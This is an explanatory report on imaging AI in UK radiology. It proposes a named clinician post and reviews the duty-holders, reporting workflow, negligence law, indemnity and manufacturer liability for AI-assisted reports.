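# A named clinician responsible for AI in UK radiology: duties, authority and liability

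## Imaging AI in UK radiology and who already answers for it

Imaging AI is software that analyses medical images to detect, measure, prioritise or describe findings. Most of it counts as a medical device in the UK, so a manufacturer has to place it on the market for a stated use, patient group and setting (its intended purpose). In the hospital, a radiologist or specially trained reporting radiographer (the reporter) still interprets the examination and signs the report. Reporters answer for the reports they sign, with or without software.

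A named clinician for AI is a proposed post in which one identified clinician in a radiology department answers for decisions about whether to buy AI software, which patients' images to run through it, whether to take a new version and when to switch it off. These decisions concern the software itself, whereas a reporter deals with one examination at a time. Ten kinds of duty-holder, from the manufacturer to the doctor who requests the scan, already have some part in imaging AI, so the case for an eleventh depends on what those ten do not cover.

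### What the software does

A detection aid flags a suspected abnormality, such as a lung nodule, a fracture or a bleed in the brain, by marking it on the image or naming it in text. The reporter sees the mark while reading the image.

A triage tool runs much the same kind of detection but uses the result to reorder the worklist, the list from which reporters pick their next case. When it flags a possible bleed, that examination moves up the list, and patients whose unflagged examinations it overtakes wait a little longer.

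Measurement tools return a number or an outline, such as the volume of a nodule or the boundary of an organ. A reporter can check the result by measuring again, but this uses up the time the tool saved. Drafting tools use a large language model, a program that generates text, to write a report for a radiologist to correct and sign. Their errors include omissions, which may well be harder to notice in fluent prose than a misplaced arrow on an image.

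One product can do several of these jobs. A chest X-ray tool might outline a nodule, measure it and move the examination up the list. Responsibility depends on how staff use each result, and two hospitals that buy the same product may use its results quite differently.

### How much of it UK departments use

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports that three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use some form of AI. The College (RCR), the professional body for clinical radiologists and clinical oncologists, received returns from the clinical director of every department. Its press notice, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, dates the census to 18 June 2026 and gives the 2024 figure as 69%.

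The 75% figure is on the high side for imaging AI because it includes AI that helps the scanner acquire images, which 41% of departments have, and AI that manages rotas (13%) or referrals and appointments (12%). For the kinds described above, the Royal College of Radiologists found that 58% of departments use AI to support image interpretation, 26% to prioritise images and 11% to draft reports. The census has no separate category for measurement. Use varies by nation. Every hospital in Northern Ireland uses AI in at least one setting, compared with 38% of health boards in Scotland.

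In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census*, published in 2025, 56% of clinical directors whose departments used AI reported no significant change in workload from it, 37% an increase and 6% a decrease. The three in ten directors whose departments used no AI were excluded. The College's *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) still gives the 56% and 37%, but as shares of "radiology departments", without mentioning this exclusion. Counted over all departments, the share reporting an increase is roughly a quarter.

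In the newer census, directors answered about each use separately. Among departments that use AI for interpretation, 15% reported more work, 13% less and nearly three-quarters no change. For prioritisation, 8% reported more work and 23% less. For drafting, 24% reported less work and the rest no change, although only about one department in nine has such a tool. The drop from 37% to 15% is not evidence of progress, because the 2024 question covered implementing and using AI as a whole, while the 2025 question covered one use at a time. Both censuses also record directors' impressions, not measured reporting times.

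One radiologist's comment in the 2025 census suggests that the extra work comes from having to check the software. The radiologist gets some help from it with acute stroke scans, but "it slows down my acute stroke reporting as I have to check the AI". The radiologist often concludes that the AI is wrong and has to explain why in the report.

### One chest X-ray from the scanner to the GP

Suppose a GP requests a chest X-ray for a patient with a persistent cough. A radiographer takes the image and marks the examination complete on the radiology information system (RIS), which manages requests, worklists and reports. The image goes to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and displays it. The next steps vary between hospitals. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*,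 a 2026 consultation draft, recommends a workflow, and somebody depends on the AI at each stage of it.

1. The "complete" status triggers the analysis. An AI platform, a separately hosted system that can run many algorithms, takes the image from the PACS and analyses it. The department relies here on its own rules about which images go to which algorithm. If a child's X-ray goes to a tool whose intended purpose covers only adults, every later stage inherits the mistake.

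2. The platform returns its results by two routes. Marked images go to the PACS, while text labels such as "pleural effusion" and any alerts go to the RIS. A further message confirms that the analysis has finished, and on receiving it the RIS moves the examination into the reporting worklist. The College calls this message essential for patient safety. It is easy to see why: in a department that wires its systems this way, an X-ray whose message never arrives may not reach the queue at all.

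3. The RIS can now sort and filter the worklist by AI finding. Whoever picks the next case relies on the flags, and relies just as much on the absence of a flag, because a cancer that the tool missed now waits behind the cases it marked. For an urgent finding, the College prefers to raise the examination's priority so that a radiologist reads it quickly.

4. The reporter opens the image and sees the AI's marks, or sees none. A clean result means something only for the conditions that the algorithm evaluates. A tool that checks for nodules and effusions gives no information about a broken rib. The College therefore wants every platform to send a declaration with its results, listing the abnormalities evaluated, the sensitivity for each (the share of diseased cases that the algorithm catches) and the specificity (the share of disease-free cases that it correctly passes).

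5. The reporter signs, and the report goes to the GP, who decides whether to reassure, treat or refer. The GP relies on the reporter and, to a degree that the GP usually cannot judge, on the AI behind the reporter.

Some people depend on the AI more directly than the GP does. An emergency doctor with access to the PACS may see the AI-marked image before any reporter has looked at it. Departments can also use the AI result to decide where a patient goes next. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) gives the example of a fast-track referral straight to a CT scan. If the AI result alone triggers the referral, the staff who book that scan also rely on the AI.

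Some platforms burn the AI's marks into a copy of the image, and a trainee who has seen that copy cannot forget the marks when reading the original. The Royal College of Radiologists favours overlays that the viewer can turn off, so that trainees form their own opinion first. Occasionally the AI result arrives after the radiologist has written the report. The radiologist may then look again and amend the report, while guarding against anchoring bias, the tendency to be swayed by a suggestion already on the screen.

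Under the same draft, radiologists keep medicolegal responsibility for interpreting the image whether or not they used AI. That responsibility is much harder to extend to an X-ray that went to the wrong algorithm or dropped out of the queue before any reporter could open it.

### Who holds which duty today

The manufacturer's duties come from the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 in Great Britain and EU Regulation 2017/745 in Northern Ireland, as the UK device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explains in its guidance on ambient voice technology. A tool needs a UKCA mark or, until 30 June 2028, a CE mark. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that a mark does not establish that the tool is clinically effective, or worth its cost, in a particular hospital. After sale, the manufacturer must by law keep collecting evidence on how the device performs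 (post-market surveillance).

The deployer is the NHS trust, health board or private provider that puts the tool into clinical use. In England it must also follow DCB0160, the clinical safety standard for organisations that deploy health software; DCB0129 is the matching standard for manufacturers. Under DCB0160 the deployer appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees how hazards to patients are identified and controlled. For imaging AI, the College expects the deployer's DCB0160 records to include plans for false positives and false negatives. The officer need not be a radiologist and also covers other clinical software, such as electronic prescribing.

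The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R, make another set of people responsible for X-rays, CT and other examinations that use ionising radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R implications for clinical practice in diagnostic imaging* lists four duty-holders: employer, referrer, practitioner and operator. For the chest X-ray, the GP is the referrer and gives the clinical reason for the request. The practitioner decides whether the likely benefit justifies the radiation. Anyone who carries out a practical part of the exposure is an operator, including the radiographer who takes the image and the reporter who interprets it. The employer, normally the trust or board, provides the written procedures that they all follow. The employer must also appoint a medical physics expert, who advises on dose, equipment testing and quality assurance.

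Ministers brought AI into this scheme in October 2024, mainly through definitions in *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. The regulations define clinical evaluation as interpreting what an exposure shows, "including the outcome and implications", and equipment now includes software that "directly assists an operator in carrying out a clinical evaluation". The Society of Radiographers' *SoR issues update on Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2024* concludes from these definitions that software cannot itself be the operator. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* states outright that only qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for clinical evaluation. The two readings agree and the wording supports them, but neither binds a court. Even the government's own *Guidance to the Ionising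 Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* is expressly non-binding and leaves the final interpretation to judges.

The amendments also require employers to keep an inventory of such software, listing the company, brand name, current version, year of first installation and year the current version went into use. To keep the inventory accurate, employers need to find out when a version changes, so it is a modest first step towards someone keeping track of the tool.

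IR(ME)R does not apply to MRI or ultrasound, so a tool that reads prostate MRI has no IR(ME)R operator and need not appear in the compulsory inventory. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests in its monitoring guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), that departments list such tools anyway. The 2024 Amendment Regulations extend only to England, Wales and Scotland, and Northern Ireland had not amended its own regulations when the College issued its IR(ME)R guidance. It is also debatable whether software that only reorders a worklist "directly assists" anyone in interpreting a case, so IR(ME)R may not cover it.

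The clinical director leads the radiology department and usually hears about problems that are nobody else's responsibility. Few have time for more work. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 census, 6% of clinical directors said they had enough time for clinical leadership.

| Duty-holder | Answers for | One examination or all | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Safety and performance of the device for its intended purpose; surveillance after sale | All, at every site | Device law; DCB0129 in England |
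| Deployer | Choosing the tool and putting it into clinical use | All, at its own sites | General duties as a healthcare provider; DCB0160 in England |
| Clinical safety officer | Oversight of clinical risk from health software | All, across many systems | DCB0160, England only |
| IR(ME)R employer | Procedures, equipment and the software inventory | All that use ionising radiation | IR(ME)R; inventory duty in Great Britain |
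| Referrer | The request and its clinical information | One | IR(ME)R |
| Practitioner | Justifying the exposure | One | IR(ME)R |
| Operator | Each practical aspect that he or she carries out, including clinical evaluation | One | IR(ME)R |
| Medical physics expert | Advice on dose, equipment testing and quality assurance | All that use ionising radiation | IR(ME)R |
| Clinical director | Running the department | All | Management post |
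| Reporter | The interpretation and the signed report | One | Professional duty; also an operator under IR(ME)R |

### Answering for a report and answering for a tool

The third column of the table distinguishes owning a report from owning a tool. Owning a report means answering for one interpretation of one patient's images, while owning a tool means answering for how the software behaves across all the examinations it is used in, including those in which nobody noticed anything wrong.

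An AI tool can get worse even while conscientious reporters sign accurate reports. Suppose an upgrade causes a detection aid to miss two more nodules in every hundred. Thirty reporters each meet one or two of the extra misses in a month, spot the nodule themselves and report it. None of them sees enough cases to know that the tool has got worse, and on a busy night one of them will eventually trust it. A reporter can also be wrong to accept a result from a tool that performs exactly as the manufacturer claims, because the patient's previous scan or blood tests, which the algorithm did not have, point elsewhere.

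The two jobs also need different evidence. A reporter needs the image and the patient's history, and can judge them in a few minutes. The owner of a tool needs rates over weeks or months, such as how often the AI and the signed reports disagree, and needs to know which version was running at the time. When something is wrong, the reporter amends the report, while the owner restricts the tool's use, challenges the supplier or switches the tool off.

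Triage is the clearest example of how AI can harm a patient without a faulty report for anyone to answer for. If a tool fails to flag an X-ray with a visible cancer and the X-ray goes unread for three weeks, the delay harms the patient even if the reporter then describes the cancer perfectly.

Responsibility for radiology reports is clear in the UK, at least on paper. The law of negligence has unsettled questions about AI, but it is clear who signed each report. Responsibility for the AI tools themselves is divided among several parties. The manufacturer monitors its tool across many hospitals, and the Royal College of Radiologists expects some health professionals to worry about vendors assessing their own products. The clinical safety officer oversees hazards across many systems, the medical physics expert's statutory role covers only ionising radiation, and the clinical director also has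 to run the rest of the department.

The Royal College of Radiologists comes closest to recommending a single owner in its monitoring guidance of March 2026. It advises each department to designate an individual responsible for monitoring AI after deployment, with regular updates to the clinical director. This is professional guidance, not law, and the individual need not be a clinician. The role as described is to monitor and report, which is separate from the power to choose a tool, accept its upgrades or order it switched off. In its deployment guidance, the College advises departments to stop using a tool that raises an immediate and significant safety concern until a remedial update is available, but leaves them to agree the procedure.

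None of IR(ME)R, the device regulations, DCB0160 or the College's guidance creates the post of named clinician for AI. A department that wants one has to establish the post and grant its authority itself.

The post's title should be "named clinician for AI" rather than "responsible clinician". The Mental Health Act 1983 already uses the latter in England and Wales for the approved clinician with overall responsibility for the case of a patient who is detained or on a community treatment order. That person can grant leave from hospital and discharge the patient from detention. If the radiology post used the same title, an organisation that runs both mental health and imaging services could have two unrelated responsible clinicians in the same policy documents, one for a patient and the other for a piece of software. Leaving "responsible" out of the title also reserves the word for the reporter,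 who remains responsible for every signed report, whoever owns the tool.

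## What the law asks of a clinician who accepts or overrides AI

No UK court has yet ruled on whether a clinician was negligent to follow or reject an AI result. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, noted in its September 2026 guidance that case law had yet to clarify the standard of care for work done with AI tools. For now, the ordinary law of negligence applies.

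The fullest attempt to work out how the law applies to harm from AI is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published on 7 July 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, chairs the Taskforce and the Ministry of Justice supports it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers only England and Wales and is not binding, but in 2019 the High Court adopted the Taskforce's reasoning that cryptoassets are property. The Taskforce concluded that existing law can deal with most harm from AI, and that software cannot itself be liable because it is not a legal person.

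### Breach, causation and loss

A patient who sues over a scan report must prove that the reporter fell below the required standard of care (breach), that this failure caused harm (causation), and that a court can compensate that harm (loss). The parties rarely dispute that the reporter owed the patient a duty of care.

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, breach of duty depends on the Bolam test, from a 1957 case. A clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of clinicians in the same field would have supported the decision, even if others would have decided differently. In Bolitho in 1997, the House of Lords added that a judge may reject the supporting opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis, although judges rarely do.

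Scotland has its own test, from the 1955 case Hunter v Hanley. A patient who complains that a doctor departed from normal practice must prove that a normal practice existed, that the doctor did not follow it, and that no doctor of ordinary skill would have done the same if acting with ordinary care. Scottish and English courts usually reach the same result. With AI, a normal practice could be hard to prove, particularly for cases where a radiologist and a detection aid disagree, because departments have had these tools for only a short time and use them in different ways.

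The Court of Appeal gave a more specific method for images in Penney v East Kent Health Authority (2000). Screeners had passed several women's cervical smears as negative, and the women later developed cancer. The judge first had to decide, as a matter of fact, what was on the slides. He then had to decide whether a reasonably competent screener could have failed to see it, and finally whether a competent screener who did see it could still have treated the slide as negative. The same steps work for a chest X-ray, and AI affects each step differently, as the cases below illustrate.

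Causation is often harder to prove than breach. The patient has to show a more than 50% chance that a competent report would have led to a better outcome. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a GP wrongly dismissed a lump under a man's arm, and the delay cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected the claim by three to two, because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay. If the delay had cut his chance from 70% to 40%, he could have won. Many claims over missed cancers depend on this sort of evidence from oncologists, which is the same whether a clinician or an AI missed the cancer.

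### When the AI is right or wrong and the reporter accepts or overrides

A reporter can accept or override an AI result, and later events or tests can show that the result was right or wrong about the patient, so there are four possible cases.

| AI result | Reporter | Can the report ground a claim? | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | No, because the report is right on that point | None needed, unless the report missed something else |
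| Right | Overrides | Yes, if no responsible body of reporters would have dismissed the result | The images, the AI output as the reporter saw it, and the reason for departing from it |
| Wrong | Accepts | Yes, if a competent reporter would have caught the error | The images, the tool's known limits, the reporter's training and what the reporter did to check |
| Wrong | Overrides | No, because the report is right on that point | None needed, unless someone acted on the AI result before the report |

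Two of the cases produce a correct report, and negligence law compensates harm, so a careless reporter who happens to agree with a correct AI faces no claim. A claim can still arise if the reporter rightly accepts one finding but misses another that the tool does not check for. An emergency doctor may also act on a false alarm before the reporter can override it, in which case the claim concerns the emergency doctor's decision.

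Suppose a detection aid marks a nodule, the reporter dismisses it as a blood vessel seen end-on, and it turns out to be cancer. The mark does not make the report negligent. Detection aids also mark harmless vessels, and the claim fails if a responsible body of radiologists would have read this one the same way. But the reporter can't argue that the nodule was easy to overlook, as they could if it had been unmarked. The dispute is instead about whether it was reasonable to dismiss it. A recorded reason, even a brief note of why the shadow looked like a vessel, gives the defence's expert something to support.

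Doctors' organisations worry most about the opposite error, in which the reporter accepts a wrong result. Medical Protection (the trading name of the Medical Protection Society, or MPS), a membership organisation that helps clinicians with claims and complaints, gives an invented example in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). A 64-year-old man has had a dry cough for three months, and an AI screens his chest X-ray and highlights nothing. "Dr A", a consultant radiologist, is reassured by the clean result. He or she reports only a prominent right hilum (the area where vessels and airways enter the lung) and attributes it to an unfolded aorta. The GP treats the man for reflux. Six months later he has lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and he dies within months.

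The clean AI result would probably not help Dr A much. NHS Resolution tells clinicians that they should always check an AI result before making a clinical decision, as with any other test. Dr A did look, and saw the prominent hilum, so the claim depends on whether a competent radiologist could have discounted it in a patient with a persistent cough. In Medical Protection's scenario, a later review found an abnormality on the first X-ray that should have prompted further investigation. This almost concedes the breach, so the case is a poor example of a clinician being blamed for someone else's mistake. The family would still have to prove causation. They allege that an earlier diagnosis would have given the man the option of chemotherapy, some tumour shrinkage and less suffering, and an oncologist would have to say that this was likely.

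The case is more difficult when a measurement tool makes a plausible error. Suppose it outlines a nodule slightly too tightly and so reports no growth when the nodule has grown. A reporter who compares the outlines by eye, as colleagues would, may have no realistic way to catch the error. In its *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co expects the defence in such a case to argue that the claim fails because the clinician reasonably relied on the tool and so was not in breach. If that argument succeeds, the patient has to claim against the trust or the manufacturer instead.

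Whether it is reasonable to rely on a tool depends on what the reporter knew about it. According to Clyde & Co, the Taskforce treats the standard as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", to be assessed using official guidance and expert evidence of what a reasonable professional would have done. A professional who does not understand the tool well enough will find it difficult to show that they used it with reasonable care. A reporter who knows that a nodule tool performs poorly near the hilum, and accepts its negative result there without looking again, is in a worse position than one who was never told. If the reporter was never told, the failure may lie with whoever ran the training.

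#### Not using AI at all

The Taskforce also gives the example, summarised in Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), of a radiologist who could be negligent for failing to use a system that is highly effective at identifying cancerous tumours and available at reasonable cost. The example fits the NHS poorly because reporters there do not buy software. If a tool became so good that all responsible departments had it, the claim would more naturally be against a trust that chose not to buy it, although a reporter who ignored an installed tool would need a reason. The Bolam test still applies, and since many departments have no AI for interpretation, a radiologist who works without it today is doing what many responsible radiologists do.

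#### When the records are missing

Patients and their lawyers may need to know what the AI displayed on a particular day years earlier. Experts can sometimes fill a gap in the record by running the image through the tool again, and the Taskforce sees such experiments as a way to deal with opaque software. This works only if somebody has kept the version that was running at the time, because otherwise the experts are testing a different product.

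Missing records can count against the defendant. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) highlights the principle of "claimant benevolence", from Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company (2010). If the defendant's own breach of duty has made the claimant's case hard to prove, the court judges the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The Taskforce suggests that this could apply where a professional should have recorded a decision about the reliability of an AI output but did not. The principle could therefore count against a reporter who overrides the AI without giving an explanation, if good practice called for one, or a trust that cannot say what its software displayed.

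The Taskforce also sees no reason in principle why courts could not relax the ordinary causation test in AI cases by applying the "material contribution" approach. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this approach allows a claimant to succeed where several parties each negligently contributed to one harm, even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. It would rarely matter for a missed tumour, where the usual question is what an earlier diagnosis would have changed.

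### How mock jurors judge an overridden alert

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2026) tested how lay people judge a radiologist who overrides a correct AI alert. The 282 participants read an invented malpractice case in which the AI flagged a bleed on a 50-year-old patient's brain CT, the radiologist reported none, and the patient came to harm. One group read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, with the AI result already available. The other read that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without the AI result and then with it. About 75% of the first group found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% of the second.

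The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the difference of about 22 percentage points comes entirely from the order of work. Participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for an independent look. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed something the AI had found than on one who missed it along with the AI. Telling jurors the AI's error rates reduced the blame.

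The newer study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* presents it as a finding about how departments should build AI into their work, but the study tested only a correct AI alert. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double read would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality, as in Medical Protection's chest X-ray case.

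The percentages are also less relevant in the UK, because English negligence trials have no jury. A judge sitting alone hears experts from both sides and must give reasons that apply Bolam and Bolitho. Scottish courts can still use juries in some personal injury cases, but clinical negligence normally goes to a judge. Judges may well share the jurors' instinct that a radiologist who looked first without help took more care. They would still need expert evidence that a single read with the AI on display fell below responsible practice, and few experts could give it when so many departments work that way. The better reason to read the image before seeing the AI output is that doing so leaves evidence of independent judgement, provided the system records that first read. However, this takes longer, and few reporting lists allow the time.

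### Why the patient sues the trust

Radiology accounted for 402 of the 10,062 clinical claims NHS Resolution received in 2022/23 (4%) and £118 million of their £5.9 billion value (2%), according to NHS Resolution's accounts, as cited in CMS's *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging*. The average radiology claim was worth about £294,000, half the average for all specialties. These figures cover NHS claims in England and do not show how many involved AI.

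An NHS radiologist almost never pays such a claim personally. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for negligence that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The patient sues the trust, and the radiologist normally appears as a witness. In England, NHS Resolution pays the damages and legal costs through the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, to which trusts contribute. Under long-standing NHS policy, trusts do not try to recover the money from the employee.

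The patient still has to prove that an individual was negligent. As Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) stress in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, the employer pays, but on the basis that the clinician was at fault. They think the patient might instead be able to claim against the hospital for its own failings, for example in training staff to use the technology. The Taskforce's emphasis on whether anyone carried out proper due diligence and testing also points towards this kind of claim.

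Hospitals also owe their patients a "non-delegable duty", which is one they cannot pass on. The Taskforce added this duty to the final version of its statement, using an NHS trust and an AI diagnostic tool as the example. The trust cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect in the tool is the developer's fault, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide. Mills & Reeve notes that the trust can then claim a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

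It is less clear how this applies to the misleading nodule outline, where the reporter acted reasonably. Mishcon de Reya reads the statement to mean that the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used. Clyde & Co says that in the same kind of case the claim against the clinician fails and the patient may have to pursue the developer or supplier. The two accounts can be reconciled if the developer was careless, since a non-delegable duty traditionally makes a hospital liable when others who do its work are careless. If the reporter, the trust and the developer were all careful, and the tool was wrong only because no tool is always right, the duty probably does not help the patient. It requires the hospital to ensure that care is taken, not that the answer is right. Whether the duty covers such a case is probably the most important question for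 the first UK judgment to settle.

A named clinician for AI would make or advise on many of the decisions that such a claim would examine, including whether the tool suited the department's patients and whether anyone tested it locally. If the clinician were an NHS employee, the trust would be vicariously liable for their negligence in that post, just as it is for a negligent report. A court would judge them against a reasonable clinician doing the same job. Few people do that job yet, so experts have no settled practice to describe, and judges would probably rely on guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists.

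#### What NHS Resolution expects

NHS Resolution confirms in its guidance that its schemes cover care involving AI, including pilots and research in which a member trust diagnoses or treats NHS patients. It considers patients "far more likely" to sue the treating organisation than the developer. It also lists questions that a claim may raise: whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to apply their own judgement, whether the AI was used in line with guidance, training and regulatory approval, and whether anyone ignored known limitations.

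The advice to check every result "always" is easy to follow when the AI marks an image, because the reporter is reading the image anyway. When the AI reorders a worklist, following the advice is much harder, because the reporter has to open the examinations at the bottom of the list to check that the AI was right not to flag them.

The indemnity schemes still cover staff who use AI without approval, as long as they do so in the course of their employment. For example, a radiologist might paste findings into a public chatbot to draft a report for an NHS patient. The indemnity protects the patient, but the radiologist may face disciplinary action. The schemes do not pay for a criminal defence where a wilful departure from approved processes amounts to gross negligence, or where prosecutors allege that it does.

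NHS Resolution wants organisations to keep a comprehensive log of contracts and permitted uses, and records of which tools and versions were in use at a given time, because claims may arrive years later. It also wants staff to be confident in documenting their clinical reasoning when they use AI. The IR(ME)R software inventory would supply some of the records, but departments need to keep its old entries to show which version was running on the day of a disputed report.

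#### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

NHS Resolution's guidance and schemes apply to England. The other nations have their own arrangements, which have much the same effect for an employed radiologist. Scottish health boards share the cost of claims through the Clinical Negligence and Other Risks Indemnity Scheme, and the NHS's Central Legal Office defends them. In Wales, health boards and trusts use the Welsh Risk Pool. In Northern Ireland, the defendants are the health and social care trusts, backed by public money. A department outside England should ask its own scheme about unapproved use and pilots, because the English answers may not apply.

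### What remains personal

Indemnity covers damages, but a clinician can also face action by a regulator. The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors, and the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) regulates radiographers. Either can investigate a registrant's fitness to practise, impose conditions, or suspend or end their registration, even if no patient has been harmed. A radiologist who signs AI-drafted reports without reading them could therefore face the GMC even if every report was correct, and falsely claiming to have checked them would make the case much more serious. One honest misreading is far less likely to lead to a sanction. NHS indemnity does not pay for representation before a regulator, which is a major reason doctors join organisations such as Medical Protection and radiographers turn to their union.

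A clinician is unlikely to face criminal liability, but a conviction can lead to prison. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, gross negligence manslaughter requires a death, a serious and obvious risk of death that was reasonably foreseeable at the time, and a breach bad enough for a jury to call it criminal. In R v Rose (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an optometrist who had failed to look at the correct retinal images of a child who later died. The court held that the risk had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had done her job.

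AI could change how that reasoning applies to radiology. Like the optometrist in Rose, a reporter who never opened a brain CT might have known nothing that made a risk of death obvious. But if the screen showed an alert for a large bleed and the reporter dismissed it without opening the scan, a prosecutor could argue that the alert gave the reporter the knowledge the optometrist lacked. No court has considered this point, and the argument would be weaker if the tool often raised false alarms.

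A claim can cost a clinician money in private work. Consultants in private hospitals are often self-employed, so there may be no employer to be vicariously liable, and they need their own insurance or indemnity. NHS Resolution covers private patients only where the treatment earns income for the trust rather than the clinician. Clyde & Co warns about "silent AI", meaning policies that neither cover nor exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions. A radiologist who reports privately with AI should get the insurer's position in writing before the first case.

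### Claims against the manufacturer

A patient can in theory sue the company that made the tool under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act imposes strict liability, so the claimant must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that anyone was careless. This looks like the obvious claim for a patient whose reporter behaved reasonably.

The Act applies to "products", which it defines in terms of goods and electricity. According to Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce thinks pure software and AI supplied as a service will probably fall outside this definition. Clyde & Co thinks radiology equipment with embedded AI might fall within it. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, which discusses the draft version of the statement, gives the example of an AI system on a CD-ROM, which would count as a product because the disc is tangible. It is hard to defend a rule under which an algorithm inside a CT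 scanner may carry strict liability but the same algorithm on a remote AI platform, which is how many departments receive it, probably does not.

Even where the Act applies, Lawton and colleagues point out that courts assess whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so later updates and any learning after delivery may not count. Manufacturers also have a "state of the art" defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Proving a defect in opaque software requires expensive experts, and most patients will prefer to sue the hospital.

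The other route is ordinary negligence, which suits cases where the reporter is blameless fairly well. According to Mandagere's summary, the Taskforce suggests that a developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew or should have known that errors in its output were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect and would cause harm. The difficulty of spotting an error therefore strengthens both the reporter's defence and the argument that the developer owed a duty. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* similarly reports that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. The patient must still prove that the developer was careless, and the developer holds most of the evidence for that.

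#### Time limits

In England, a patient normally has three years to start a negligence claim. The period runs from the injury or, if later, from when the patient knew or should have known that the injury was significant and that the defendant's conduct might have caused it. For children, the period starts at 18. A judge can allow a late claim. Under the 1987 Act, a claimant also has three years, but loses the right to sue ten years after the manufacturer put the product into circulation.

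The ten-year limit matters for imaging because an early cancer or a slowly growing aneurysm can take years to become apparent. If a manufacturer releases a version in January 2022, a reporter using it misses a nodule in October 2026, and the patient learns of the miss in June 2030, the negligence claim stays open until June 2033. A claim under the Act, if software counts as a product at all, ends in January 2032. Whether an upgrade starts a new ten years is uncertain. NHS Resolution warns trusts that product liability law may not cover delayed harm. It advises them to use the contract to require adequate cover from the manufacturer and a clear route for recovering the cost of a claim. Lawton and colleagues warn that a supplier may have used its contract to exclude any right clinicians have to seek a contribution.

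The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing product liability, including whether the definition of a product should cover software. Medical Protection, in June 2026, and Clyde & Co, in late July, both expected a public consultation before the end of the year. Any change in the law will take longer. The law will probably change first in Northern Ireland, where a new EU directive that treats software as a product is expected to apply from 9 December 2026.

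### Is the clinician a liability sink?

Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians could absorb liability for AI's errors, as a heat sink draws heat away from a component, despite having no say in the AI's design and little understanding of how it works. They compare the clinician to the driver of a partly automated car who has to take over with less than a second to spare.

The argument rests partly on psychology and partly on litigation. In the standard design, an AI makes a recommendation, which the clinician accepts or replaces. Clinicians find it hard to supervise automation, and the AI may make them doubt their own judgement. Deciding before consulting the AI does not help much, because the clinician faces the same dilemma if the AI disagrees. When something goes wrong, the clinician is the easiest to sue, because the claim needs less evidence than one against the developer and the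 employer's vicarious liability guarantees that someone can pay.

Clinicians believe they are liable when they use AI. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), clinicians held mock diabetes and obstetrics consultations with actors as patients, using a simulated AI tool in six designs that gave varying amounts of information and direction. The clinicians and actors all agreed that the clinician would be liable, whatever happened. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025), which had 40 participants, including three radiology specialists, clinicians at one NHS trust in the West Midlands also felt ultimately liable for outcomes. Such beliefs can lead people to switch a tool off, but they are not evidence of what a court would decide.

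Doctors may face an allegation of negligence if they reject a correct AI output, or a claim if they follow a wrong one. Medical Protection therefore wants legislation to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability. It argues that this would encourage doctors to use AI, give developers a reason to make safer tools, share responsibility more fairly and protect the NHS from the cost of defective products. A health department spokesperson told Pulse that the department would review the recommendations. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recognised the liability-sink risk in its September 2026 report but made no specific recommendation on product liability, which disappointed Medical Protection.

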